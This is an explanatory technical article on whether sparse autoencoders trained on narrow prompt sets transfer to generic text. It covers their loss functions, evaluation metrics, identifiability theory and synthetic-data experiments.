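# Do sparse autoencoders trained on narrow prompt sets work on generic text?

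## What a sparse autoencoder learns and what it means for it to transfer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a language model to break them into parts that people can interpret. SAEs are one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what neural networks compute. The large published SAEs were trained on varied text such as web pages, books and code. Some researchers use fewer resources by training on a single task or kind of prompt, but it is then unclear whether the parts the SAE finds describe the model in general or only how it processes those prompts.

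### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, each layer of the model computes a vector of numbers called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, this vector has 4,096 entries, and a single entry rarely has a clear meaning. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, starting from two hypotheses about how models represent concepts. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, called a feature. The superposition hypothesis adds that networks store more features than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another.

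A high-dimensional space has room for many directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, placed 32,768 random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The most similar pair had a cosine similarity of 0.09, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. Small overlaps do little harm as long as features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at once. Each activation should then be a sum of a few features from a very large set, and an SAE is meant to identify those few. He and colleagues note that other researchers have published counterexamples to this view, but they still use it as a helpful framework.

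### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $x$ with $d$ entries and computes $n$ latents from it, with $n$ usually several times larger than $d$. The decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ from the latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard ReLU version as

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

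Each latent has its own row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and its own column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The encoder subtracts an offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the activation, takes the dot product with the latent's row and adds a bias. ReLU then sets negative values to zero. The result, $z_i$, is how strongly latent $i$ fires. The decoder multiplies each $z_i$ by that latent's column, called its decoder direction, sums over all latents and adds the offset back. The decoder directions together form the dictionary, and their number is its width. Latents are meant to capture features, but nothing in the construction guarantees that a decoder direction is one the model uses.

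Training adjusts all of these parameters to minimise, on average over the training activations,

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' strengths, weighted by the coefficient $\lambda$. The SAE could reduce this penalty by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening the decoder columns to compensate, so Templeton and colleagues multiply each strength in the penalty by the length of its decoder column. The penalty still pulls all strengths towards zero, including the correct ones. The loss is computed only on text in the training set.

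Two later designs change how the SAE sets latents to zero. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents for each activation, sets the others to zero, and is trained without the L1 penalty. A JumpReLU SAE sets any latent below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

TopK and JumpReLU can behave differently on unfamiliar text. TopK activates the same number of latents on any input, so the count can't show that the text is unfamiliar. JumpReLU uses a fixed threshold, so its count can change. He et al. train with TopK, then convert to JumpReLU with a threshold that gives an average of 50 active latents on the training text. On documents of 8,192 tokens, eight times the training length, the average rose to 55, and reconstruction error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data. This shift was mild, and the SAE had been trained on broad text.

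### What the standard numbers measure

L0 is the average number of latents active per activation. Templeton and colleagues kept it under 300 in SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. More active latents make reconstruction easier, so comparing two SAEs' reconstruction accuracy means little unless their L0 is similar.

Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction accounts for:

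$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|x_t - \bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $t$ runs over tokens and $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. Take three tokens with two-dimensional activations (4, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 4). Their mean is (2, 2), and their squared distances from it are 8, 4 and 4, or 16 in total. If the SAE returns (3, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 3), the squared errors are 1, 1 and 2. Explained variance is then 1 − 4/16, or 75%.

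The formula varies between papers. He and colleagues divide by the squared length of the activation itself, without subtracting the mean. Pooled over the same three tokens, that denominator is 40, so the same reconstructions score 90%. The score also depends on the text. Activations from one prompt template tend to lie close together, and if their squared distances from their own mean added up to only 5, the same total error of 4 would score 20%. Percentages from narrow text and web text therefore have different denominators. Comparing two SAEs on the same text is cleaner, ideally with one of them trained on it.

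A worse distortion occurs in some models, where activations are so large that up to 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction (Delisle and Tan, 2026, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*). An SAE that reconstructs this direction well scores highly almost regardless of how well it reconstructs the others. One dictionary could explain 99.96% of the total variance and still leave 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

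Loss increase asks what the error does to the model. Researchers replace the activations at one point in the network with their reconstructions, let the model carry on, and record how much its next-token loss rises. Loss recovered turns this into a percentage by comparing it with the damage from deleting the activation altogether. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) the definition is

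$$1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{SAE}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}},$$

where CE is the model's average cross-entropy loss, and $\text{CE}_{\text{zero}}$ is that loss when zeros replace the activation, an operation known as zero ablation.

Zero ablation is an easy baseline to beat. Zeroing the residual stream, the main channel that carries information from layer to layer, damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues report that their largest SAE, with 16 million latents on GPT-4, scored 98.2% on this measure. But with the SAE's reconstructions in place, GPT-4 had the same loss as a model trained with about 10% of its pretraining compute.

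Mean ablation is stricter because it replaces activations with their average instead of with zeros. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 2.4 with the SAE, to 12.0 under zero ablation and to 4.0 under mean ablation. The SAE recovers 96% of the loss relative to zero ablation and 80% relative to mean ablation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, prefer the mean because it preserves whatever is constant across a task's prompts, such as their grammar. The score then reflects only how well the SAE captures what differs between prompts. Much less is constant across generic text, so this baseline changes with the text too.

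Dead latents are latents that never fire over a long stretch of text, commonly 10 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues found about 2% dead in their smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead without countermeasures, and 7% in their 16-million-latent SAE with countermeasures. These counts refer to the training distribution, where a dead latent is wasted capacity. A latent that never fires on some other text may still work, because that text may not contain what it responds to.

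### Why train on narrow text at all

The most obvious reason to train an SAE on a narrow prompt set is that it takes less data and compute. Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens to train their GPT-4 SAE. Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs with 1,024 latents on 20,000 prompts from one task, in which the small model GPT-2 Small must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. The models differ too much in size for these figures alone to show how much a narrow prompt set saves, but almost anyone has enough compute for the smaller job. Makelov and colleagues call these task SAEs, and call SAEs trained on activations from generic text full-distribution SAEs. They also point out that a narrow training set leaves room for a more extensive search over hyperparameters, the settings that the experimenter must choose by hand. In their runs, the dictionary width and the L1 coefficient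 mattered most.

The other motive for training on a narrow domain is capacity. A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, and on broad data the training loss favours using them for common patterns. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues, using medical text, that broad training leaves few latents for fine distinctions within a specialist domain, so a domain-specific SAE should describe that domain better. It reports medical latents that are more specific and easier to interpret than those in *Gemma Scope* (2024), a suite of broadly trained SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. This is evidence about a narrow SAE on its own domain, and it doesn't show how the same SAE would perform on other text, such as a football report. The argument for specialising doesn't require the SAE to be useful there.

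### Three senses of transfer

People who say that an SAE "transfers" to new text may mean that its reconstructions remain accurate there. This is the easiest claim to check, and explained variance and the increase in loss on the new text test it directly.

Transfer may instead mean that each latent keeps its meaning on new text. For example, a latent in an SAE trained on hospital notes might fire on "discharge" whenever a patient goes home. On web pages, it might fire only for that sense of the word, or also for batteries, rivers and soldiers leaving the army. It would be hard to tell which from the hospital notes alone. Makelov and colleagues score interpretations of latents by precision (how often the property is present when the latent fires) and recall (how often the latent fires when the property is present), which they combine into an F1 score. Templeton and colleagues measured precision,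 which they call specificity, and found recall harder to measure at scale.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes an SAE trained on chat data and scores its latents on other datasets twice, once with the labels they received on the chat data and once after relabelling them on each new dataset. A latent that does well only after relabelling still tracks something in the new text, but its old label does not describe what that is.

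Or they may mean that interventions keep their effect. If adding a latent's decoder direction to the activations makes the model write about a topic on the training prompts, it should do the same on other text. Templeton and colleagues rightly treat this influence on behaviour as a separate claim from specificity that needs its own evidence. A latent can fire in exactly the right places while its decoder direction has little effect on the output, for instance because the output depends mainly on another direction for that concept.

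In practice, an SAE can have one of these properties without the others. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four SAE designs reached 71% explained variance on synthetic data whose true features were known, yet recovered only 7–9% of those features. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible activation, but would reveal no structure. Latents can also be interpretable yet give only weak control over the model. Makelov and colleagues found interpretable latents for their task in full-distribution SAEs, but often had to change 32 or more at once to get a measurable effect on the model's answer. Those SAEs were trained broadly and tested on a narrow task, the reverse of the case at issue here. A latent could also keep its meaning when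 reconstruction is poor. The "discharge" latent could work flawlessly on web pages even if the SAE reconstructs them badly because it lacks latents for everything else.

The three claims also differ in how easy they are to test. *SAEBench* (2025), the standard suite of SAE tests, treats the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy as "necessary but not sufficient" and adds tests of meaning and causal effect. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited that suite by running each test five times on one unchanged Gemma Scope SAE. For the steadiest test of whether a few latents can classify a text property, a gap of only 0.008 between two single-run scores counts as a real difference. For a test of whether changing latents changes the intended fact in the model's answer, the gap must reach 0.075, so a small drop in an intervention score on new text may be noise. Two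 other intervention tests, at some settings, gave worse scores the longer an SAE had trained. No test separated SAEs as cleanly as reconstruction error, which probably helps explain why so many transfer results are about reconstruction.

### New text and new models

Much of the published work on SAE transfer examines whether an SAE trained on one model works on another. Typically the SAE is trained on a base model, which has only been pretrained, and tested on the chat model fine-tuned from it. He et al. distinguish three things that can change: the language model, the text the SAE was trained on, and the task it is used for. Applying a narrow SAE to generic text changes only the text.

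He et al. changed both the model and the text in their test. They ran SAEs trained on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on the instruction-tuned version as it processed real chat histories, and saw no significant degradation except at the last layer. At one middle layer, the loss increase was smaller than on the base model (0.090 against 0.162). They think this happened because the chat data was more robust to the SAE's errors, not because the SAE fit better. That is a good reason not to compare raw loss increases across different texts.

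*Gemma Scope* reports a similar result for Gemma 2 9B. On the chat model's own responses, SAEs trained on the base model raised the loss almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat model. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports the same pattern for Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. The base model's SAEs performed comparably at five of the six depths tested but worse at the deepest.

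These results are weak evidence about narrow training. The Llama and Gemma SAEs were trained on broad text, so their dictionaries already had latents for a wide range of content, and fine-tuning seems to have left most of the underlying directions in place. An SAE trained on one prompt template has no training activations for most of what the model can represent. It could transfer to the chat version of its model when the template stays the same and still fail on ordinary web text.

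## Why the training text limits what the dictionary can represent

Training an SAE minimizes its average loss on the training text, so anything that doesn't change that loss has no influence on training, however much it matters on other text. A few lines of algebra show four ways this can damage an SAE trained on narrow text.

### Directions that never vary

Let $w$ be a unit vector for which $w \cdot x = c$ for every training activation $x$. If every prompt describes a shopping trip, $w$ might be the direction for legal language. The offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ can supply $c$ on its own. A decoder direction with a component along $w$ would add an error whenever its latent fired, so training shrinks that component towards zero, and eventually no latent can change the output along $w$. On generic text, $w \cdot x$ varies from token to token but the SAE's output along $w$ stays at $c$, so all of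 that variation becomes reconstruction error.

The encoder fails differently. Its weights along $w$ multiply $w \cdot (x - b_{\text{pre}})$, which is zero on the training activations once the offset equals $c$. The gradient of the loss with respect to these weights is then zero, so they stay close to their random starting values. On generic text, $w \cdot (x - b_{\text{pre}})$ is no longer zero, so these weights randomly shift the strength of every latent.

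A rough calculation suggests that each shift is small. In 4,096 dimensions, a random encoder row of length 1 has a typical weight of 1/64 along any direction. If an activation has length 64 and half its squared length lies in directions that never varied during training, the shift is about 0.7. If 50 equally strong features at right angles made up that activation, each would have a strength of about 9. The shift is too small to hide a feature of that size, but it can wrongly activate any of the SAE's thousands of latents that are near their thresholds.

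Real activations are seldom exactly constant along a direction, so it matters how much variation is enough to earn a latent. Suppose a feature at right angles to all the others appears with strength $a$. A latent that fires with strength $z$ contributes $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ to the loss, which is lowest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. Without the latent, the loss would be $a^2$. If the feature appears in a share $p$ of tokens, the latent lowers the average loss by

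$$p\,(a - \lambda/2)^2.$$

A feature weaker than $\lambda/2$ doesn't get a latent, however often it appears. The dictionary has room for only some of the stronger features, and it won't include one that hardly ever appears in the training text.

### Shared properties in the decoder bias

Suppose every training activation contains the same property, with direction $s$ and strength $c$. For example, all the prompts might be in English. A latent for $s$ would add $\lambda c$ to the L1 penalty on every token. The offset $b_{\text{pre}}$, which is also the decoder's bias, can add the same vector, $cs$, without any penalty, so the loss is lowest when the bias represents the property.

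*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) describes the usual recipe for training TopK SAEs, in which the bias starts at the geometric median of the training activations, the point with the smallest total distance to them. If all the activations share a property, the bias starts with it too.

On a German web page, the decoder bias still adds the "English" component $c\,s$ to each reconstruction, which creates a squared error of $c^2$ per token. No latent removes this error, because a latent that subtracts "English" would not have improved reconstruction of the training text. The encoder also subtracts $c\,s$ from activations that never contained it, which lowers or raises every latent whose encoder row overlaps with $s$. These errors don't appear on the training prompts, where the bias is exactly right.

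Refitting the bias on new text helps only partly. If a share $q$ of the new tokens has the property, the old bias causes an average squared error of $(1-q)c^2$. Refitting replaces $c$ with the best constant, $qc$, which lowers the error to $q(1-q)c^2$. If half the tokens are in English, the error halves from $c^2/2$ to $c^2/4$. To remove the rest, the SAE needs a latent that fires when the property is present.

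### Features that always occur together

Let $u$ and $v$ be orthogonal unit vectors representing two features. In the training text, the features always appear together, each with strength 1, so the activation contains $u + v$. Two separate latents reconstruct this sum with strengths of 1 and 1, for an L1 penalty of $2\lambda$. A single latent with decoder direction $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs it with strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the L1 objective favors the merged latent because its penalty is lower. The merged latent has a similar advantage in a TopK SAE because it takes up one of the $k$ places instead of two.

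The problem appears on text that contains only $u$. Assume that the encoder is tied, meaning that it uses the same direction as the decoder, and has no bias. Then

$$z = u \cdot \frac{u+v}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \hat{x} = z \cdot \frac{u+v}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{u+v}{2}.$$

The error is $(u-v)/2$, with a squared length of 1/2, so the SAE loses half the squared norm of $u$. Its reconstruction also includes $v$ at half strength, although $v$ is absent from the input. Anyone who labelled the latent from the training prompts would have had equal reason to call it "$u$" or "$v$".

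Variation in strength doesn't fix this by itself. Suppose the two strengths always add up to 2 and each stays between 0.5 and 1.5. Two latents pointing along $1.5u + 0.5v$ and $0.5u + 1.5v$ can rebuild every such activation exactly, with a penalty of 1.58 instead of the 2 that separate latents for $u$ and $v$ would incur. The lower-penalty directions move closer to $u$ and $v$ as the strengths vary more widely, but they reach $u$ and $v$ only when the training text contains each feature without the other. A dictionary with too few latents can also mix features that merely tend to occur together, an effect known as feature hedging.

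### Rare concepts need wide dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues measured how common a concept must be to get its own latent. They took 100 to 200 words in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), counted how often each word appeared in a proxy for the SAEs' training data, and looked for a matching latent. In all three SAEs, a concept was more likely than not to have a matching latent once its frequency passed a threshold slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents.

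The widest SAE had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was a little under one occurrence in 12 million tokens. The shares of dead latents in the two smaller SAEs imply thresholds near one in 2.7 million and one in 1 million. By extrapolation, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but even in the widest SAE only about 60% of them had a latent.

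The formula $p\,(a - \lambda/2)^2$ gives one reason to expect this pattern. If features are at right angles and rarely coincide, an SAE with $n$ latents minimises its loss by covering the $n$ features for which the formula gives the highest values. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/n$. If feature frequencies also follow this law and the features have similar strengths, the threshold falls in proportion to $1/n$. Templeton and colleagues also speculate that Zipf's law may explain the pattern.

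This is why training an SAE on a specialised corpus helps it represent rare concepts from that domain. Suppose a drug name occurs once in 100 million tokens of web text and once in 10,000 tokens of medical text. By the same rule, an SAE needs about 100 million live latents to represent it when trained on the web text, but only about 10,000 when trained on the medical text. However, a concept that the medical corpus never mentions has $p = 0$, so a latent for it would not reduce the training loss, and the SAE won't learn one however wide it is.

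Templeton and colleagues studied SAEs trained on broad text, so applying their rule to a narrow corpus is an extrapolation. They also point out a confound. The SAEs' training data closely resembled Sonnet's pretraining data, so a concept that was rare in the SAE's data was also rare in the model's. In the formula, narrowing the SAE's training text raises $p$ for the chosen concept, but $a$ depends on the model. If the model represents that concept only faintly because it was rare in pretraining, $a$ stays small, and the benefit will be smaller than the rule predicts.

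The rule also complicates any test of small task SAEs on generic text. If Makelov and colleagues had trained their 1,024-latent SAEs on web text instead, the rule predicts that the SAEs would have latents only for concepts that occur at least about once in 1,000 tokens. This prediction extrapolates far beyond the measured widths, but it suggests that some of a task SAE's failure on web text would come from its width. A fair test would therefore compare the task SAE with a broadly trained SAE of the same width.

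A dictionary can sometimes represent a concept that has no latent of its own by combining more general latents. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which could be expressed as "large non-capital city" plus "in New York state". A dictionary trained on a narrow prompt set has fewer such general latents to combine.

### What the identifiability theorems require of the data

The four derivations address special cases of the older mathematical question of when activations determine their underlying features. Suppose every activation is a sum of a few features, $x = Aa$, where the columns of $A$ are the feature directions and $a$ lists their strengths. Identifiability theorems give conditions under which the activations determine $A$, except for the order and scale of its columns, which no data can determine.

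*Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) solves the case with as many features as dimensions, where each feature is active at random and independently of the others. About $n \log n$ activations are enough to determine $n$ features. No method can work with many fewer, because every feature has to appear in at least one activation. If each feature is active with probability $\theta$, it takes about $(1/\theta)\log n$ activations for all of them to appear. For 4,096 features, that is about 34,000 activations if each feature appears once in 4,096 activations, and over 8 million if each appears once in a million.

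The proof shows why independence matters. Each feature's strengths across all activations form a row of mostly zeros. Adding the rows of two features that occur at different times gives a row with more nonzero entries than either original row. The true rows are therefore the sparsest that any combination of the data can produce, which makes them recognisable. If two features always occur together, adding their rows creates no new nonzero entries, so this argument no longer separates them.

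Under the superposition hypothesis, there are more features than dimensions. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives two conditions under which the dictionary is still unique with probability one. No two different combinations of up to $k$ features may produce the same activation, and the data must include $k+1$ random activations for every possible set of $k$ active features. With 1,000 features, three active at a time, there are 166 million such sets, so the theorem requires 665 million activations. With 32,768 features, 50 active at a time, it requires more than $10^{160}$ activations, far more than any text corpus, broad or narrow, could provide.

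Later work shows that far fewer supports can be enough. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) replaces the requirement for every support with the singleton intersection property, which means that the supports containing a given feature have no other feature in common. If $u$ appears once with $v$ and once with $t$, the two supports share only $u$. If $u$ always appears with $v$, all of its supports also contain $v$ and the condition fails, as in the merged latent example. For 1,000 features, 1,000 well-chosen supports meet the condition, but the proof then requires hundreds of millions of activations from each support. The data requirement becomes realistic when the supports are random. *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013) proves recovery from a number of activations only slightly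 more than proportional to the number of features, provided that very few features are active at once.

Two recent papers state conditions for SAEs in particular. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a modified form of its own training method recovers all the features under certain conditions. One condition is low co-occurrence. Among the activations that contain a given feature, the share that also contains any particular other feature must be far below $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of features. In a simulation with 256 features, this limit is 1/16, or about 6%, and recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached it. The features must also be balanced, meaning that none is far rarer than the most common one.

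Nelson and colleagues study whether two SAEs trained on the same data learn nearly the same dictionary. Their theorem requires that no two latents always fire together, that no latent appears in only one support (the set of latents active on an input), and that the strengths vary within each support. Directions that fire together must also be nearly at right angles to each other, and reconstruction error must be low. These conditions all concern the distribution of the training data, so the guarantee does not extend to other text.

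Prompts built from a template don't meet most of these requirements. In prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", only the names, the place and the object change.

| Condition on the data | Stated by | What happens in a template |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature appears | Spielman and colleagues | Most of the model's features never occur |
| No two features always occur together | Garfinkle and Hillar, Nelson and colleagues | Features for the fixed words and grammar arrive as a block |
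| Strengths vary within a support | Hillar and Sommer, Nelson and colleagues | The fixed opening words give nearly the same activation each time |
| Features have comparable frequencies | Chen and colleagues | Some features are in every prompt, single names in only a few |

A template violates them less when the SAE is trained on activations from every position in the prompt than when it is trained on activations from the last word alone, because activations from every position contain more combinations of features.

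### What is proved and what is only plausible

Two of these failures affect any method, even a perfectly trained SAE. If a feature never appears in the data, the data can't determine its direction. If two features always appear in the same ratio, the data determine only their sum, which can be split into two parts in infinitely many ways.

The other conclusions are weaker. Most of the theorems give sufficient conditions, so violating one removes the guarantee but doesn't prove that the SAE will fail. Broad text also violates many of these conditions. Nelson and colleagues trained standard TopK SAEs several times on activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using 512 million tokens of broad text. Between runs, the sets of active latents overlapped by only 40% on average (the number of latents in common divided by the number active in either). The theory therefore can't predict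 how much worse a narrow SAE will be than a broad one.

Agreement between runs wouldn't show that a narrow SAE has found the true features, either. If $u$ and $v$ always occur together, every run may learn the same merged latent. Nelson and colleagues describe stability as a minimum requirement for finding the true features. Their conditions apply to the SAE's own latents, and a merged latent can satisfy them.

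The derivations of the bias and the merged latent also describe the solution with the lowest loss, which real training may not reach. Real reconstructions are imperfect, and the explained variance of at least 65% that Templeton and colleagues report can leave as much as 35% of the variance unexplained. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example in which two features never occur together, but a dictionary that replaces both with their average still fits the data within a loose tolerance. That dictionary returns the same $(u+v)/2$ as the merged latent. So even features that the training text separates may end up merged if reconstruction is poor.

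*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE can recover the true features when almost every activation contains only one of them. SAEs trained on language models are far from meeting this condition, since dozens of latents are active on each token.

### Why a narrow dictionary might still transfer

The same mathematics also supports transfer. In the model $x = Aa$, the text determines which features are active and how strongly, while the language model determines $A$. If the model uses one direction for "Paris" in a travel guide, a court ruling and a prompt template, an SAE that finds this direction in the template can also use it on the other two texts. Hillar and Sommer prove that when their conditions hold, any sparse method that reconstructs the data must recover the original dictionary, so two very different corpora that both met the conditions would yield the same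 directions.

There is evidence that models reuse directions widely. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs only on text, yet the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also fired on pictures of it. In each of the other languages they tried, that latent also had the highest average activation of any latent on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article. They could also change the model's output by turning on latents in contexts where those latents were normally inactive. However, these SAEs were trained on broad data, in which the bridge had appeared in many contexts, so the results leave open whether narrow training can find the directions that the model reuses.

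Even if an SAE has learned a feature's direction, its encoder must still detect that feature among others that were absent from the training text. If those other features point in random directions, the interference should be manageable. With a typical overlap of 1/64, 50 unfamiliar features of equal strength would together disturb a latent by about 11% of one feature's strength. Features with related meanings are a bigger problem because their directions are often close together. Templeton and colleagues found latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. A latent in a narrow SAE may fire on all such related features if the training text never required the SAE to distinguish them.

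*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) tests the dictionary separately from the encoder. Given the true dictionary of a synthetic dataset, an algorithm that works out the active features afresh for each activation recovered them almost perfectly, even in combinations absent from the training data. An SAE's encoder instead applies a fixed rule learned from its training activations, which can make it less accurate on new combinations (the amortisation gap). A correct decoder direction can therefore be useful on generic text even if the encoder trained with it is not.

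All of this depends on the SAE having found the right direction, which narrow text often prevents. The theory suggests that results will vary by latent. In the template with Mary and John, the names change freely from prompt to prompt and appear in many pairings, so a latent for "Mary" has a fair chance of working on a web page. Features that stay fixed throughout the template have no chance of getting a latent that works there, and the SAE will add some of them to every sentence on the page through its bias.

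## Experiments on synthetic data with known features

When an SAE reconstructs ordinary text badly, researchers can't tell from the size of the error whether the dictionary lacks the right directions or the encoder picks the wrong latents. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers build artificial activations from features they chose and compare each decoder direction with the true one. Chanin used such data to check some of the SAEBench tests, because an SAE's true quality can be computed only when the features are known.

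Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, treat synthetic data as a minimum test for SAEs. The linear representation hypothesis holds by construction, so an SAE design that fails on this data is unlikely to work on a real model. Each activation is a sum of about 34 features from a set of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. Some features are common and others rare, many are correlated, and some form hierarchies in which "dog" can be active only when "animal" is. None of the five designs they tested recovered the features perfectly, even though the training and test data came from the same distribution.

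### The amortisation gap

The amortisation gap is the accuracy an SAE loses because its encoder applies one fixed rule to every activation. Per-sample inference keeps only the dictionary and solves a new problem for each activation $x$:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - W_{\text{dec}}z\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

Suppose two feature directions have a dot product of 0.5, and only the first feature is active, with strength 1. An encoder whose rows match the feature directions computes 1 for the first latent and 0.5 for the second. The second latent fires wrongly unless its threshold is at least 0.5, but that threshold would also keep it from firing when its own feature is weakly active. Per-sample inference sets the second latent to zero, because the first latent alone reconstructs the activation.

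Training can turn an encoder row away from features that interfere with it, but when there are more features than dimensions, the row can't be at right angles to all of them. Training tends to reduce the interference that occurs most often in the training text, and the resulting direction may be wrong for other text.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an amortisation gap is unavoidable when features outnumber dimensions and at least two can be active at once. Before the ReLU, the encoder's outputs can vary in only as many independent ways as the activation has dimensions, which is too few to match every sparse combination of features. The proof doesn't establish how large the gap must be. They also ran a test with no change of distribution, using 16 features in 8 dimensions with three active at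 a time, and gave each method the true dictionary. An encoder with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE's encoder, and per-sample inference scored highest.

A more powerful way of choosing latents doesn't always produce a better SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. These SAEs reconstructed the synthetic activations well by exploiting chance overlaps between features, without learning the true features.

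### Withholding combinations of features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues test what happens when familiar features appear in new combinations. They draw a random matrix of feature directions, choose $k$ active features for each example, and give each active feature a random strength between 0 and 1. The activation is the sum of the active features' directions, weighted by their strengths.

The synthetic data has 100 features, with 10 active at a time. In the training data, feature 1 appears only with features 2 to 50, while features 51 to 100 appear in other examples. In the test data, feature 1 is always active, and the other nine active features all come from 51 to 100. A simple classifier predicts from each method's output whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5.

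The main methods differ in where the dictionary comes from and how they find the active features.

| Method | Dictionary | How it finds active features |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The true one | Solves each activation separately |
| Classical dictionary learning | Learned by alternating between strengths and directions | Solves each activation separately |
| SAE | Learned together with an encoder | Applies the encoder once |
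| Frozen decoder | Copied from a trained SAE | Solves each activation separately |

The baseline is a linear probe, a classifier applied directly to the activations. If feature 1 always occurs with certain other features in training, the probe can learn to predict it partly from their directions, which misleads the probe when those other features change.

Besides classification accuracy, Barin-Pacela and colleagues report the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when the latents match the true features perfectly. To compute it, they pair each latent with one true feature, choosing the pairs that match best overall, and average the correlations between the strengths of the latent and the feature in each pair.

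At every size tested, up to 10,000 features, the oracle scored at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and at least 0.83 on withheld ones, where its classification accuracy was about 97%. The withheld combinations are therefore solvable with the right dictionary. With up to 500 features, classical dictionary learning reached 92% accuracy on withheld combinations, compared with 83% for the linear probe. SAE outputs gave no consistent advantage over the raw activations.

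The SAEs scored poorly even with more training data. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, classical dictionary learning rose from an MCC of about 0.5 with 100 examples to 0.98 with 1,000. ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 examples, and JumpReLU SAEs fell below 0.1. These scores are for feature combinations seen in training. The SAEs did worse on withheld combinations, but most of their shortfall was already present on the familiar ones.

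A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the shift. It uses three features in two dimensions, and the training data contain the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3) but not (1, 3). Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave the SAE's encoder an extra layer with 256 units. The SAE then recovered the training pairs almost perfectly, but the better fit didn't help with the new pair, because the SAE assigned every example of it to a combination from training.

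### Is the dictionary or the encoder at fault?

To separate the encoder's errors from the decoder's, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's decoder and replaced its encoder with per-sample inference. If the encoder were the main problem, the score should have risen close to the oracle's. It mostly stayed between 0.15 and 0.4, while classical dictionary learning on the same task reached 0.75 to 0.95 at the smaller sizes. The SAEs' decoder vectors had the correct lengths but the wrong directions. They conclude that the learned dictionary is the main bottleneck.

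The encoder also activated mostly the wrong latents. With 5,000 features, 10 of them active, ReLU SAEs activated about 120 latents, of which under 1% matched active features. TopK SAEs activated about the right number, but only 3% of those matched active features.

TopK at small scale is an exception to the general conclusion. With 100 features, its decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and per-sample inference with that decoder scored about 0.87 on withheld combinations. The TopK SAE's own outputs scored far lower, so its encoder seems to have been the larger problem at that size. The paper is inconsistent about whether this advantage lasts, since it disappears at 5,000 features according to the text, but a figure caption gives a similarity above 0.9 at every size.

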